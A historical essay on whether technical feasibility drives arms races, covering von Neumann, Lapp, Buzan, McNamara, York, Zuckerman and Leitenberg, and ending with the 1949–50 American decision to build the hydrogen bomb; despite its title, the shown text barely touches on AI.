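# Technical possibility as a driver of arms races, from nuclear weapons to AI

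## What the claim says, and what would confirm or refute it

An arms race is a build-up in which rival states compete to gain or deny a military advantage, beyond the routine replacement of ageing weapons. Scholars have long disagreed about what keeps such build-ups going. The most familiar explanation is that each side arms because the other does. Another is the technological imperative, the claim that once a weapon is technically possible, states will develop and deploy it, whether or not their strategy requires it. Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs), made the claim prominent in *Arms Beyond Doubt: The Tyranny of Weapons Technology* (1970). The argument developed around nuclear weapons, and people now also apply it to artificial intelligence.

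The cause of an arms race affects what governments can do to slow it. If rivalry drives the build-up, a treaty that reassures both sides can help. If the pressure comes from laboratories, armed services and contractors inside the state, governments need to change budgets and institutions. But if technical feasibility alone is enough, neither remedy will achieve much, and governments would have to control research before anyone knows whether the weapon works.

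### Where the idea comes from

Versions of the idea circulated before Lapp's book, and most of them concerned technology in general. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked well-known Americans, including the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, to picture the United States in 1980. Most wrote cheerfully, according to The Free Press. The exception was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had advised the American nuclear weapons programme and by then sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran it.

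Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that offensive weapons had become too effective for any defence to be ready in time. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. He doubted that governments could suppress the dangerous technologies, for several reasons. The branches of science and technology are so intertwined that nobody can stop one without stopping the rest. Useful and harmful techniques lie close together, and attempts to separate military science from open science had succeeded for only perhaps five years at a time. Because harmful techniques have military value, any state that breaks a ban gains an edge over those that keep it, so a ban would have to hold worldwide. An authority strong enough to enforce one could exist only if states had already settled their quarrels. The most important reason,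 in his view, was that prohibition conflicts with the whole spirit of industrial civilisation.

He came closest to the technological imperative near the end of the essay, where he wrote of weapons still more terrible than nuclear ones that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". Although this reads like a law of nature on its own, he was predicting how people would behave, and he thought better political arrangements might lead them to act differently. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that "what could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done", and he closed by putting his hope in patience, flexibility and a long run of small, correct decisions. Such advice would be pointless if technology settled the outcome.

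His main example also shows how hard it is to say what counts as "possible". He expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades, and feared climatic warfare. Larry Kummer, who annotated a reprint of the essay (Fabius Maximus, *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, 2018), observed that more than sixty years later scientists were still far from being able to predict the effects of such intervention.

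Hasan Ozbekhan, a planning theorist, gave the idea its most quotable form. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan reversed the phrase in a chapter titled *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled "'Can' implies 'ought'". He called the title almost a riddle and used it to describe the condition of a society that regards technology as triumphant. His subject was normative planning, which decides what ends people ought to pursue before choosing the means. In that context, "can implies ought" is a bad habit of reasoning that planners should correct.

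Writers also credit Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who invented holography, with the maxim that whatever can be made will be made, but the attribution is weak. Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes* has one line of his with a page reference, from *Innovations* (1970), and it is about the need to repair the damage done by yesterday's technology. Gabor seems to have taken nearly the opposite view to the maxim in an earlier book, *Inventing the Future*, which Lemelson-MIT's *Dennis Gabor* dates to 1963. According to a later article on the book, also titled *Inventing the Future*, he held that science lets people shape their environment and that how they shape it is largely a matter of free choice. None of these three men is a secure source for the popular slogan "if it can be done, it will be".

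By 1977 the idea had a settled place in political theory. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* included a section called "The Technological Imperative and the State". It also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an organisation that owns a powerful tool finds purposes for it. For weapons, this idea is more useful than the slogan because historians could look for this process in the files.

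### Three versions of the claim

People often mean different things by "the technological imperative", and they tend to use evidence for a modest version of the claim to support a bold one.

The strong version of the claim is that if a weapon can work, some state able to build it will deploy it, even if no strategist can say what it is for. The probability of deployment given feasibility would then be close to 1, regardless of strategic need.

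According to the moderate version, technical feasibility creates pressure on states to buy more than their strategy requires. Engineers promote what they have invented, officers dislike passing up an improvement, and a working prototype is easier to defend in a budget meeting than a drawing. Officials sometimes resist this pressure. If the moderate version is right, states should end up, across many decisions, with more weapons, or more capable ones, than their own strategic analyses justify.

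In the weak version of the claim, general technical progress, much of it civilian, keeps making existing forces obsolete, so a state that wants to remain a military power has to keep up. Better engines, electronics and materials will appear whether or not a defence ministry asks for them. Such a state can skip a particular aircraft or missile, but it can't leave its forces as they are for thirty years.

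Someone who shows that armed forces everywhere modernise has supported the weak version only. It does not follow that any specific weapon was unavoidable.

### Buzan's three explanations

The British scholar Barry Buzan (1987), in *An Introduction to Strategic Studies*, set the technological imperative beside two rival explanations of why states arm.

Action-reaction is the explanation of arms build-ups as each side's response to the other's weapons, actual or expected. The word "expected" carries much of the weight. A major weapon takes years to develop, so a government that waits to see what its rival deploys will answer late. It therefore reacts to forecasts, and if both sides forecast cautiously, each may be responding to something the other never intended to build. (Lewis Fry Richardson put the mutual response into equations.)

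The domestic-structure explanation attributes the build-up to interests within the state. Laboratories need new projects, military services compete with one another for money and missions, firms want production to continue, and legislators want jobs in their districts. Once these interests have become permanent institutions, the build-up can continue largely regardless of what the rival does, although the rival remains useful as a justification.

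Buzan's third explanation is the technological imperative, and his use of the term is closest to the weak version. On this view, states use military research funds to speed up the general advance of knowledge in industrial societies and try to steer it, but they did not create it, and it would continue without their efforts. Civil and military technology share a base, so even a government that closed every weapons laboratory would still get new military options from civilian industry. Von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques lie close together is much the same.

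Buzan therefore separates racing from routine modernisation. Two states that replace their old tanks with better ones in the same decade may simply be keeping pace with the same advance in engineering, even if they look like racers. Each would have bought the new tanks at about the same time whatever the other did. Racing requires an effort to change the military relation between the two or to stop the other from changing it, and this should show up as faster growth or larger numbers than replacement explains.

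In 1998 Buzan and Eric Herring reworked his 1987 book as *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* and tried to remove its technological determinism. They argue that the pressures that lead states to acquire weapons strongly shape world politics but don't directly determine what happens, which leaves states more control than the 1987 book allowed.

### How technology enters a rivalry

The three explanations overlap mainly in the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic analysis in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The dilemma can arise even if neither state wants war. A state that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure that they are for defence, so it buys its own, and the first state then has more to fear.

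Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming others. The other is the offence-defence balance, or how easy attack is compared with defence, given the technology of the time. Jervis suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, both sides can be secure at once. If it is more, each side has reason to outspend the other, and perhaps to strike first. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

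Most of the examples involve nuclear weapons, and a few terms recur. A warhead is the part of a missile that carries the explosive. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can carry warheads between continents, usually defined in treaties as a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are several warheads on one missile, each sent to its own target. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming missiles or warheads. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's weapons and military sites rather than the population and industry in its cities.

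A technical change can make striking first and owning more missiles attractive, even if neither government's intentions have changed. Suppose two states keep ICBMs in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires 100 missiles at 100 silos destroys about 80 missiles, fewer than it used, so it gains nothing by going first. If each missile carries three warheads, the same 100 missiles can attack 300 silos and destroy about 240 missiles.

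The security dilemma makes the technological imperative harder to test. A government that knows a weapon is feasible must allow for a rival building it, so the weapon can cause alarm before it exists. Feasibility then drives the build-up through fear of the rival, and without that rival the weapon might never be built. Von Neumann relied on the same mechanism when he argued against bans, warning that competition would reward whoever broke them. Much of what looks like technology driving an arms race may be rivalry under technical conditions that give an advantage to whoever moves quickly.

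### What would count as evidence

A weapon passes through four stages: research, development, deployment and use. Development means making the weapon work, and deployment means putting it into service. A state can develop a weapon without deploying it. The versions of the claim make different predictions about each stage.

| Stage | Strong version | Moderate version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
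| Research | Scientists pursue every weapon idea that new knowledge opens up | Laboratories pursue more ideas than the armed services request | Advanced states fund military research with or without a particular rival |
| Development | Every workable idea becomes a working weapon | Projects often begin before anyone has written a military requirement | New weapons follow advances in civilian industry |
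| Deployment | The weapon enters service even if planners see no need for it | States buy more than their own analyses call for | Newer models replace old ones at a fairly steady pace, in calm years too |
| Use | No prediction, unless "exploited" in von Neumann's sentence means use in war | Planners find targets and missions for weapons they already own | No prediction |

The strong version is the easiest to refute. One weapon that worked and that a state could afford, but that no state ever deployed, would refute it as a universal law, and a fair number of such weapons would refute it as a rule of thumb. The claim needs a time limit, because otherwise its defenders can always reply that the weapon will be deployed later. It also needs a measure of feasibility that does not depend on whether the weapon was deployed, such as a successful test, possession by another state, or the judgement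 of engineers at the time. Without one, every deployed weapon counts as feasible and every undeployed weapon as not yet feasible, so no evidence could refute the claim.

The evidence for or against the moderate version is the order of events and the quantities bought. The claim gains support when a laboratory proposed a weapon before there was a strategic reason for it, or when a programme continued after the threat that had justified it disappeared. It would fail if the records usually showed planners stating a need, engineers meeting it, and purchases stopping at the stated number. This is hard to test because strategy rarely requires a fixed number of weapons, and officials who want a weapon can write a strategy that requires it.

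States without an obvious enemy offer the best test of the weak version. If a neutral country replaces its aircraft as often as two neighbours hostile to each other, technical progress is a good explanation for all three. If the pace of modernisation rises and falls with political tension, rivalry is a better explanation. A technically advanced state that let its forces fall behind for decades without becoming less secure would count against the idea that technical progress compels states to keep up.

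A deployed weapon usually fits both the technological imperative and its competing explanations, so separating them requires other evidence, such as cancellations. Suppose a state develops a weapon to defeat a rival's new system, and the rival then abandons that system. If the action-reaction explanation is right, the state should drop or shrink its project. If it continues, either domestic interests or the pull of the technology could be responsible. To tell those two apart, one would look for weapons that had no powerful sponsor, or that the service meant to operate them opposed. If such weapons rarely reach deployment, the driver is mostly institutional.

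The claim concerns how often feasible weapons are deployed, so testing it requires counting the feasible weapons that never were. Suppose states had the means to build 100 kinds of weapon and deployed 40 of them. A historian who studies only those 40 will find that every one was feasible, that most had enthusiastic inventors, and that many went ahead over objections. Deployment will seem inevitable once a weapon is feasible, yet the true rate is 40 per cent. Social scientists call the error of studying only the deployed weapons selecting on the dependent variable.

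The error is easy to make because deployed weapons leave budgets, photographs and memoirs, while an idea that a committee rejected may leave a single memorandum. But not every missing case is evidence of restraint, meaning the decision not to develop or deploy a weapon within reach, or to give one up. A project that engineers dropped because it did not work is no evidence of restraint, and a ban on a weapon that nobody much wanted is weak evidence. Even so, including the missing cases can change the conclusion. In his notes on von Neumann's essay, Kummer remarked that nuclear weapons had so far spread less than people in the 1950s expected, which a list of the states that built them would not show.

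## What scientists and officials who built the weapons said

Much of the evidence for the technological imperative comes from people who had designed nuclear weapons or managed the budgets that paid for them. From the late 1960s, some of them said publicly that technology had pushed the arms race beyond what strategy required. They disagreed about whether this pressure came from industry, the laboratories, military planning, or the rival's reactions.

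### Lapp's case

In 1945 Lapp petitioned against the use of the atomic bomb he had helped develop. According to TIME, he worked for a long time as a nuclear specialist for the Defense Department before he cut his ties with all government projects, which left him free to criticise them.

On the jacket of *The Weapons Culture* (1968), Lapp promised to explain "how the tyranny of weapons technology has taken over our society", and two years later he took the subtitle of *Arms Beyond Doubt* from the same phrase. In his June 1968 review, *Tyranny of Arms*, Barton Bernstein found that most of the earlier book dealt with the narrower subject of the American plan for an ABM system. Lapp warned that the Soviet Union would respond to the system with more missiles and a stronger defence of its own. Bernstein thought the warning valuable but complained that Lapp offered "no genuine social analysis",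 because he pointed to the connections between the military, industry, science and the universities without explaining how they arose or worked.

Lapp (1968) made his argument most briefly in *The Weapons Industry Is a Menace*, an article for the *Saturday Evening Post*. He wrote that when a weapons system becomes "ripe", it "dominates its makers". His example was missile defence. The United States had spent $4 billion on research and development, so powerful groups were urging production before the government decided to deploy anything. The government then chose Sentinel, a thin, $5 billion defence against Chinese missiles. Lapp thought the price might rise to $40 billion.

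Most of the article, however, is about money and votes. Lockheed had won $10.6 billion in defence contracts in seven years, and the government accounted for 86% of its sales. Another 37 companies had each done more than $1 billion of business with the Pentagon in the same period. Members of Congress who voted against a weapon risked their constituents' jobs. All this belongs to the domestic-structure explanation. Technology matters in Lapp's account mainly because it makes weapons so complex, and the facts about them so secret, that neither the public nor Congress can judge the sellers' claims. In a speech at the University of Washington, he called the ABM decision political, a move to "deprive the Republicans of a defense issue". On that account, the coming election was President Johnson's reason for deciding to deploy a system that research had made possible.

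Lapp also tried to calculate how much would be enough. He estimated that 45 missiles, each carrying 3 to 10 warheads, could strike 200 Soviet cities with a total of 60 million inhabitants. Their combined explosive power would be 21 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The figures are consistent, since hitting 200 cities would take four or five warheads per missile, and each city would receive about 105 kilotons, several times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But he assumed that every missile would survive, work and reach its target. His argument for stopping at a small force also depended on MIRVs, which had not yet entered service and were among the new technologies that alarmed him.

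Lapp offered to triple his requirement to 135, still less than a tenth of the American force. Figures from Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, support that comparison. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), he counted 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 on submarines. McNamara set a higher requirement than Lapp, saying that 400 weapons of about a megaton each, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy more than a third of its population and half its industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 such weapons, over five times as many.

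Lapp wrote that the United States had stockpiled more than 50,000 nuclear weapons. That figure was about 60 per cent too high even against the stockpile's peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967. The total was secret when he wrote, and the Defense Department declassified it in 2010. The error does little to weaken an argument about excess, since 31,000 is also far more than 400, but it suggests that by 1968 he no longer had an insider's access to the facts.

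His remedies were modest, and he himself called them inadequate. He wanted a National Analysis Council to give Congress independent advice on weapons, beginning with a proposed new bomber. He also suggested limits by region and by contractor, such as refusing new contracts to any company that, like Lockheed, already did more than half its business with the Defense Department. Elsewhere he proposed deterring China with a patrol of Polaris missile submarines instead of the ABM system. *No Time to Slack Off on Arms Control*, a July 1970 editorial in AIP's *Physics Today*, reported that he also proposed a deterrent of as few as 30 missile submarines. These could survive a surprise attack and devastate cities in return, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy most of an enemy's missile sites.

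Lapp thought military research "should never cease", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. If people cannot resist building a weapon once it is technically ready, endless research will keep producing such weapons, and a council of analysts would review each one just when the pressure to build it was greatest. His proposals make sense only if a well-informed Congress could refuse to buy a finished weapon. So despite his language about tyranny, Lapp held the moderate version of the claim.

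### McNamara on momentum and reaction

Lapp's best quotation comes from McNamara's speech to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Michael Krepon reprinted the main passages in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). McNamara said that a "mad momentum" was built into the development of every new nuclear weapon. He said that when a system works well, the government comes under pressure from many directions to buy and deploy it "out of all proportion to the prudent level required".

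His wording is more careful than the famous phrase suggests. He described pressure on officials but did not say they must give in to it. He limited the claim to weapons that work, and his complaint was about their quantity. His claim does not imply that states deploy weapons they have no use for.

In the same speech, McNamara gave a second explanation. He said that the Soviet Union and the United States influenced each other's plans, and that actions by either side, "or even realistically potential actions", would set off reactions by the other. He said this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race. The two explanations can work together, since momentum at home may produce a larger force than a country needs, and its rival may then respond. McNamara did not say which mattered more, and he said little about who was applying the pressure at home. A writer in The New York Review of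 Books accused him of glossing over the military-industrial complex. Years earlier, James Gavin, a general who had run the Army's research, had complained about fierce pressure from arms manufacturers.

McNamara ended the speech by endorsing a limited ABM system, the kind of deployment he had just warned against. Krepon called the speech "deeply conflicted". In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he privately advised against an ABM system meant to protect cities from a Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" by enlarging its offensive force. This matched his public remarks about reaction, which suggests he believed that part of the speech.

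The record gives less support to technical momentum as a driver. On 5 December 1962 McNamara told President Kennedy that estimates of how many nuclear weapons the country required were uncertain, and recommended that it "take that requirement and double it and buy it". He thought this was money well spent. In this case the excess came from a senior official's caution, and he did not mention engineers promoting a new device.

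The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that a government that expects its rival to build more weapons does not automatically respond, and that its decision depends on what it would have to give up. He gave the example of McNamara, whose reason for not building a thick ABM defence was the growth of the Soviet missile force. Believers in action-reaction also commonly claimed that Washington always overestimated Soviet plans and armed against its own exaggerations. In the first of his two articles, Wohlstetter tested this claim against 51 newly declassified American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers and concluded that the United States had failed to foresee how fast those forces would grow.

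### The men who ran military research

Herbert York ran the Livermore weapons laboratory and then, under Eisenhower, became the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering, the official who decides which technical ideas receive money. He later negotiated for the United States on a nuclear test ban. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, York (1988) summed up his life as "on the one hand making weapons, and on the other talking peace".

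In another interview York described the people who came to his office to promote new systems. They analysed the intelligence, decided what the threat was, invented a way to meet it, and worked hard to sell their invention to the authorities. He thought they were sincere and that their self-esteem depended on the work. In his view the country needed them, but if officials "let them run rampant" they would gain more influence than was good for the country. York connected this with Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, famous for its warning about the military-industrial complex, in which Eisenhower also warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". According to an American Institute of Physics article, Eisenhower had in mind the "hard-sell technologists" who exploited the alarm over Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite.

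York (1970) subtitled *Race to oblivion* "a participant's view of the arms race". That April, in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control* (1970), he told senators that American military power had risen steadily since 1945 while national security had fallen. At the end of the war no foreign state could attack the country directly. By the early 1950s a Soviet bomber attack could have caused tens of millions of American casualties, and by 1970 a missile attack could have caused 100 million or more. York thought this decline in security followed inevitably from the way both countries exploited science for weapons, not from inaction by officials.

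Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British defence minister from 1960 to 1966, went further in a passage from *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982). Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar, quoted it at length in *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control* to attack it. Zuckerman wrote that the man in the laboratory, not the soldier, sailor or airman, first proposes an improved warhead. The new warhead then requires a new missile, and the new missile requires a new system to fit into. By the end the technician has begun "the process of formulating the so-called military need", and the service chiefs mostly pass his views on to ministers. York described officials who had to be persuaded, whereas in Zuckerman's account the people who should have been asking whether the weapon was useful had already become its advocates.

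John Foster, who took over the Pentagon research post in 1965, did not want to slow the process down. He had spent seventeen years at Livermore, where he rose to director (Foster, 1968, *Interview I*, an oral history). In a later session, Foster (1969) discussed an aircraft whose development had brought unwelcome surprises. He said new designs often bring such surprises, such as added weight or drag that differs from what the engineers expected. He saw no reason to depart from "an aggressive policy in research and development".

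Foster testified to the Senate in 1968 that two things drove most American military research. One was new scientific and technical possibilities that his department thought it should exploit. The other was possible threats, which he said were usually things Americans had thought the enemy might do, and seldom things the enemy had done. Foster was defending his budget, yet he described the process in much the same way as York and Zuckerman, who were warning against it. This makes it harder to dismiss their accounts as the regrets of retired weapon-makers.

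### How a possibility becomes a weapon

Several distinct processes are mixed together in this testimony. Some of them begin long before anybody proposes a weapon.

The physicist Kosta Tsipis described what he called the "building-block" principle in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977. Engineers develop technologies for separate reasons. When enough of them have matured, somebody sees that they can be combined into a new system that nobody had planned, or that people had imagined years earlier but could not build. The Polaris submarine combined a compact nuclear reactor with inertial guidance, which lets a vessel or missile track its own position without outside signals. The modern cruise missile needed miniature electronics and a small, efficient jet engine. Remotely piloted aircraft became practical once engineers had new sensors and cheap, light radio links that an enemy could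 not jam.

Tsipis concluded that major weapons rarely result from a firm decision by political or military leaders to create them. This makes control difficult, because a legislator looking for the start of a weapons programme may find only separate technical improvements, such as a better engine or a smaller circuit, each with its own legitimate purpose. But he did not think the outcome was fixed. Leaders still choose which of the available systems to fund, how much and when, and some are never deployed. He wanted arms-control experts to monitor a wide range of technologies before those choices were made.

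Weapons can also change character through gradual improvement, without any new system. The journalist Deborah Shapley called this "technology creep" in a series of articles in *Science* in 1978. The figures York gave the Senate on missile accuracy show how far it can go. The German V-2 of 1944 missed by about 4 miles at a range of 200 miles. Ten years later, American designers expected an intercontinental missile to miss by 5 miles at a range of 5,000, 20 times better relative to range. By 1970 the usual public estimate was a quarter of a mile at the same range, another factor of 20. Accuracy relative to range had improved 400-fold in about 25 years, doubling roughly every three years.

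Such improvements are important because accuracy matters far more than explosive power against a small, hardened target such as a missile silo. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the yield (the energy released), so a warhead that lands three times closer can do the same job with about 1/27 of the yield. York gave almost the same ratio, a factor of 3 in accuracy for a factor of 25 in yield. He calculated that a 200-kiloton warhead with a typical miss of an eighth of a nautical mile would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Two or three guidance upgrades could thus turn a missile bought to retaliate against cities into a counterforce weapon. Each upgrade might look like maintenance in the budget, but a cautious planner on the other side would have to prepare for the result.

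Spending on development also creates political pressure to continue. In economic terms, the $4 billion already spent on missile defence was irrelevant to whether the next $5 billion was worth spending, but it had paid for engineers, laboratories, test ranges and project offices, whose staff believed in the system and stood to lose if the government cancelled it. Lapp thought that legislators made this worse, and noted that Congress had insisted on about $1.5 billion for a nuclear-powered aircraft against the best scientific advice. Such support can keep a doubtful weapon alive for years, but it does not always succeed. The nuclear aircraft project collapsed, as did many others. Leitenberg listed the B-70 bomber, the Navaho cruise missile and the Cheyenne helicopter among programmes that officials cut because they were obsolete, too expensive or unable to perform.

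Foster described a process in which planners prepare to counter their own inventions. Suppose an American engineer thinks of a decoy that would fool a radar. His colleagues who design radars now know that such a decoy is possible, and they can't be sure that a Soviet engineer hasn't thought of it too. McNamara's rule for calculating forces was to assume a "worst plausible case", so the radar designers design a radar that can see through the decoy. The missile designers learn of the better radar, assume that the Soviet Union may build one, and start on a better decoy. York told the Senate that early American work on ABMs and multiple warheads had gone largely like this, with the country's own designers of defence and offence challenging each other, and that Soviet programmes became decisive only later.

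Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the boldest conclusion. In his 1972 talk *Human Values and the Technology of Weapons*, he said that the United States had introduced every significant new strategic weapon for three decades and was running a technological race "only against ourselves". The Soviet Union usually followed three to five years later. He summed up the attitude behind the race as "Whatever is possible must be developed; whatever is developed must be deployed". This is the strong version of the claim that technical possibility drives arms races, but Feld was diagnosing what he called a military death wish, and his talk contains exceptions. The United States could have deployed a primitive anti-ballistic missile system in 1963 or 1964 but refrained because it would not have worked well. Feld also credited molecular biologists with undermining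 the Army's biological weapons programme by declining to join it, and he hoped that other inventive scientists would likewise withhold their talents.

Feld's picture of a race with one runner leaves out that planners need an enemy in mind to ask what the enemy might do. In 1971 Foster, then the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that without a Soviet or other foreign threat he would be the first to ask it to cut his budget "to zero". He may have been exaggerating, but inventing threats at home can keep research going only while officials believe that someone hostile could carry them out. This makes it a form of action-reaction in which the other side's action is imaginary.

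### Leitenberg's reply

Leitenberg thought the insiders had misunderstood their own position. He called Zuckerman's account "fatuous" because political and military leaders put the scientists in the laboratories and paid them. He argued that officials ask for particular materials and capabilities and allocate money to find them. If knowledge seems to creep towards better weapons, as Shapley said, it is because governments set up the system to do this. He found it ironic that several leading spokesmen for the technological imperative had spent much of their careers managing military research.

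He applied the same reasoning to Eisenhower. In a November 1957 broadcast, the president said that after the Korean War his administration had chosen to rely more on modern science and less on numbers of men. Three years later, Eisenhower warned the country about a scientific elite that his own decisions had helped create.

Leitenberg disagreed with Tsipis, pointing to major weapons that began with an order from above, including the atomic and hydrogen bombs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. The objection is serious because these are the most important weapons in the argument, and nobody could have assembled them from parts already available.

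His criticism refutes the idea that military technology develops by itself, but not the moderate version of the claim. A government can pay a laboratory to look for anything that might be useful, without knowing what it will find, and then come under pressure to buy the result. The scientists are employees, but they also supply the ideas and much of the advice on whether to adopt them. Settling the matter would require knowing how often proposals came from developers and how often from the armed services that would use the weapons. Leitenberg acknowledged that his study had not tried to weigh this "push" from developers against the "pull" from the services. Ulrich Albrecht, whom he cited as holding the opposite view to Zuckerman, held in 1983 that scientific and technical staff inside military research had little or no influence over it.

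Leitenberg was most persuasive about the slogan that science cannot be stopped. He noticed that military research managers liked to say both that progress could not stop and that they did not want it to, and they then made sure that it continued. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, their conditions included an aggressive programme of underground testing and modern laboratories that would attract and retain scientists. After the first Soviet-American agreements on strategic arms in 1972, Foster presented Congress with eight new or accelerated programmes, including a bomber and a missile submarine, as a "timely and credible hedge" against the agreements ending or breaking down. Officials who had used hostility to justify research were now also using an agreement to limit hostility. Soviet leaders behaved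 similarly, going ahead with the SS-20 missile, new submarines and more accurate warheads during the détente of the mid-1970s.

Critics of the arms race had often helped to keep research going. For nearly fifteen years independent scientists advised against deploying one ABM system after another, and each time they recommended more work on the next so that the country would not be taken by surprise. Lapp's wish for research without end was common among opponents of deployment, and that research kept leading to new systems, which they then opposed. Zuckerman came to reject this position, and in Stockholm in 1983 he called for a halt to the funding of military laboratories, particularly those in East and West that designed nuclear weapons.

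### What the witnesses could know

York's account of who came to his office and what they were selling is good evidence, as is McNamara's account of what the armed services asked for and what he recommended to two presidents. Both men were describing a process they had taken part in, and their accounts did them little credit. Their testimony shows that technical enthusiasm and salesmanship reached the highest levels of government, and that some proposals came with both a threat and a response to it.

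The witnesses were less well placed to judge how often the pressure succeeded. An official remembers a weapon he failed to stop better than the many proposals he quickly rejected. He also could not observe what would have happened without the pressure, since a president worried about an election or a Soviet programme might have bought the weapon anyway. Some witnesses also had reasons to prefer one explanation. A retired weapon designer spreads the responsibility when he blames momentum, and a serving research director protects his budget when he blames the enemy.

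Insiders disagreed about the cause as well. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised the government on arms control, wrote in the 1970s that turning science into a deployed weapon takes many planned steps over years or decades, each of which is a political choice. In *Science, technology and the arms race* (1981), he attributed the continuing build-up to the superpowers' use of nuclear weapons "primarily as political tools".

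Almost all of these witnesses were American or British, and they could say little from experience about decisions in Moscow. Leitenberg called evidence on Soviet military research "extremely sparse". Anyone who relies on American memoirs will tend to find American causes. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, said in a remark quoted by Arms Control Wonk that the Soviet Union built up its forces when the United States did, and went on building "when we slow down". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, reversed Feld's account and maintained that American programmes since the 1960s had been reactions to opponents' weapons and foreign policies. That claim is as sweeping as Feld's, and it is hard to reconcile with Foster's admission that the threats were usually ones his own side had thought of.

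Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, later recalled that a new design for the hydrogen bomb was too "technically sweet" to argue against. York attributed the origins of multiple warheads largely to competing designers, but Leitenberg thought York had picked out one element and left out the history of the decisions. In both cases the committees and officials involved left papers, which can settle some of these disputes where memory can't.

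## What the decision records show: the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles

People who believe in the technological imperative most often cite the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). The hydrogen bomb became a standard example because Oppenheimer called its design "technically sweet", and York presented MIRV as a weapon that officials could hardly have stopped. Both weapons entered service, so the useful evidence is the order of events. If feasibility drove these decisions, engineers should have had a workable design before the government committed itself, and the strategic reasons should have come later.

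### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, such as those of plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists in the 1940s called the Super, also fuses light nuclei, chiefly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so designers who know how to ignite it can add as much as an aircraft can carry.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) recounts that the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed the idea of a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942. By February 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, feared that the deuterium fuel would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would help, but it was extremely hard to produce. The laboratory's leaders gave the project a low priority for the rest of the war.

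Most of the leading scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, some more than once. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again by 1947. Teller hardly wavered. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that opponents could only delay it by some years. He added that international control would have a firmer basis if governments knew the full extent of the danger. This is close to the strong version of the claim that technical possibility drives arms races, and Teller wrote it more than five years before anyone had a workable design.

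The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and his allies, among them the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, responded by pressing for an all-out effort to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its outside advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. But only a full test could show whether a given model worked, and the country might need many such tests.

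Their main objection was that a bomb that could devastate hundreds of square miles would be useful mostly for killing civilians. Six members wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Both groups considered that the Soviet Union might go ahead anyway, and answered that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. In the same report, they still asked for more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and backed "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to improve a fission explosion. The six also said that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the Super was feasible, apparently because they expected a successful test to make restraint harder.

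The Super would also have taken resources from weapons that already worked. History News Network's *On the Eve of Destruction* puts the American stockpile at around 170 atomic bombs. Each kilogram of the material used to make tritium took up reactor space that could have produced plutonium for 75 more bombs.

The commissioners usually decided for themselves whether to develop a new type of bomb. But in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they said they could not finally resolve the question of the hydrogen bomb, which left it to President Truman. Advocates of the bomb told the government that the Soviets would build one sooner or later. They argued that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst, and they denied that it differed morally from any other weapon. Participants in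 the last meeting later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. He announced the programme on 31 January 1950.

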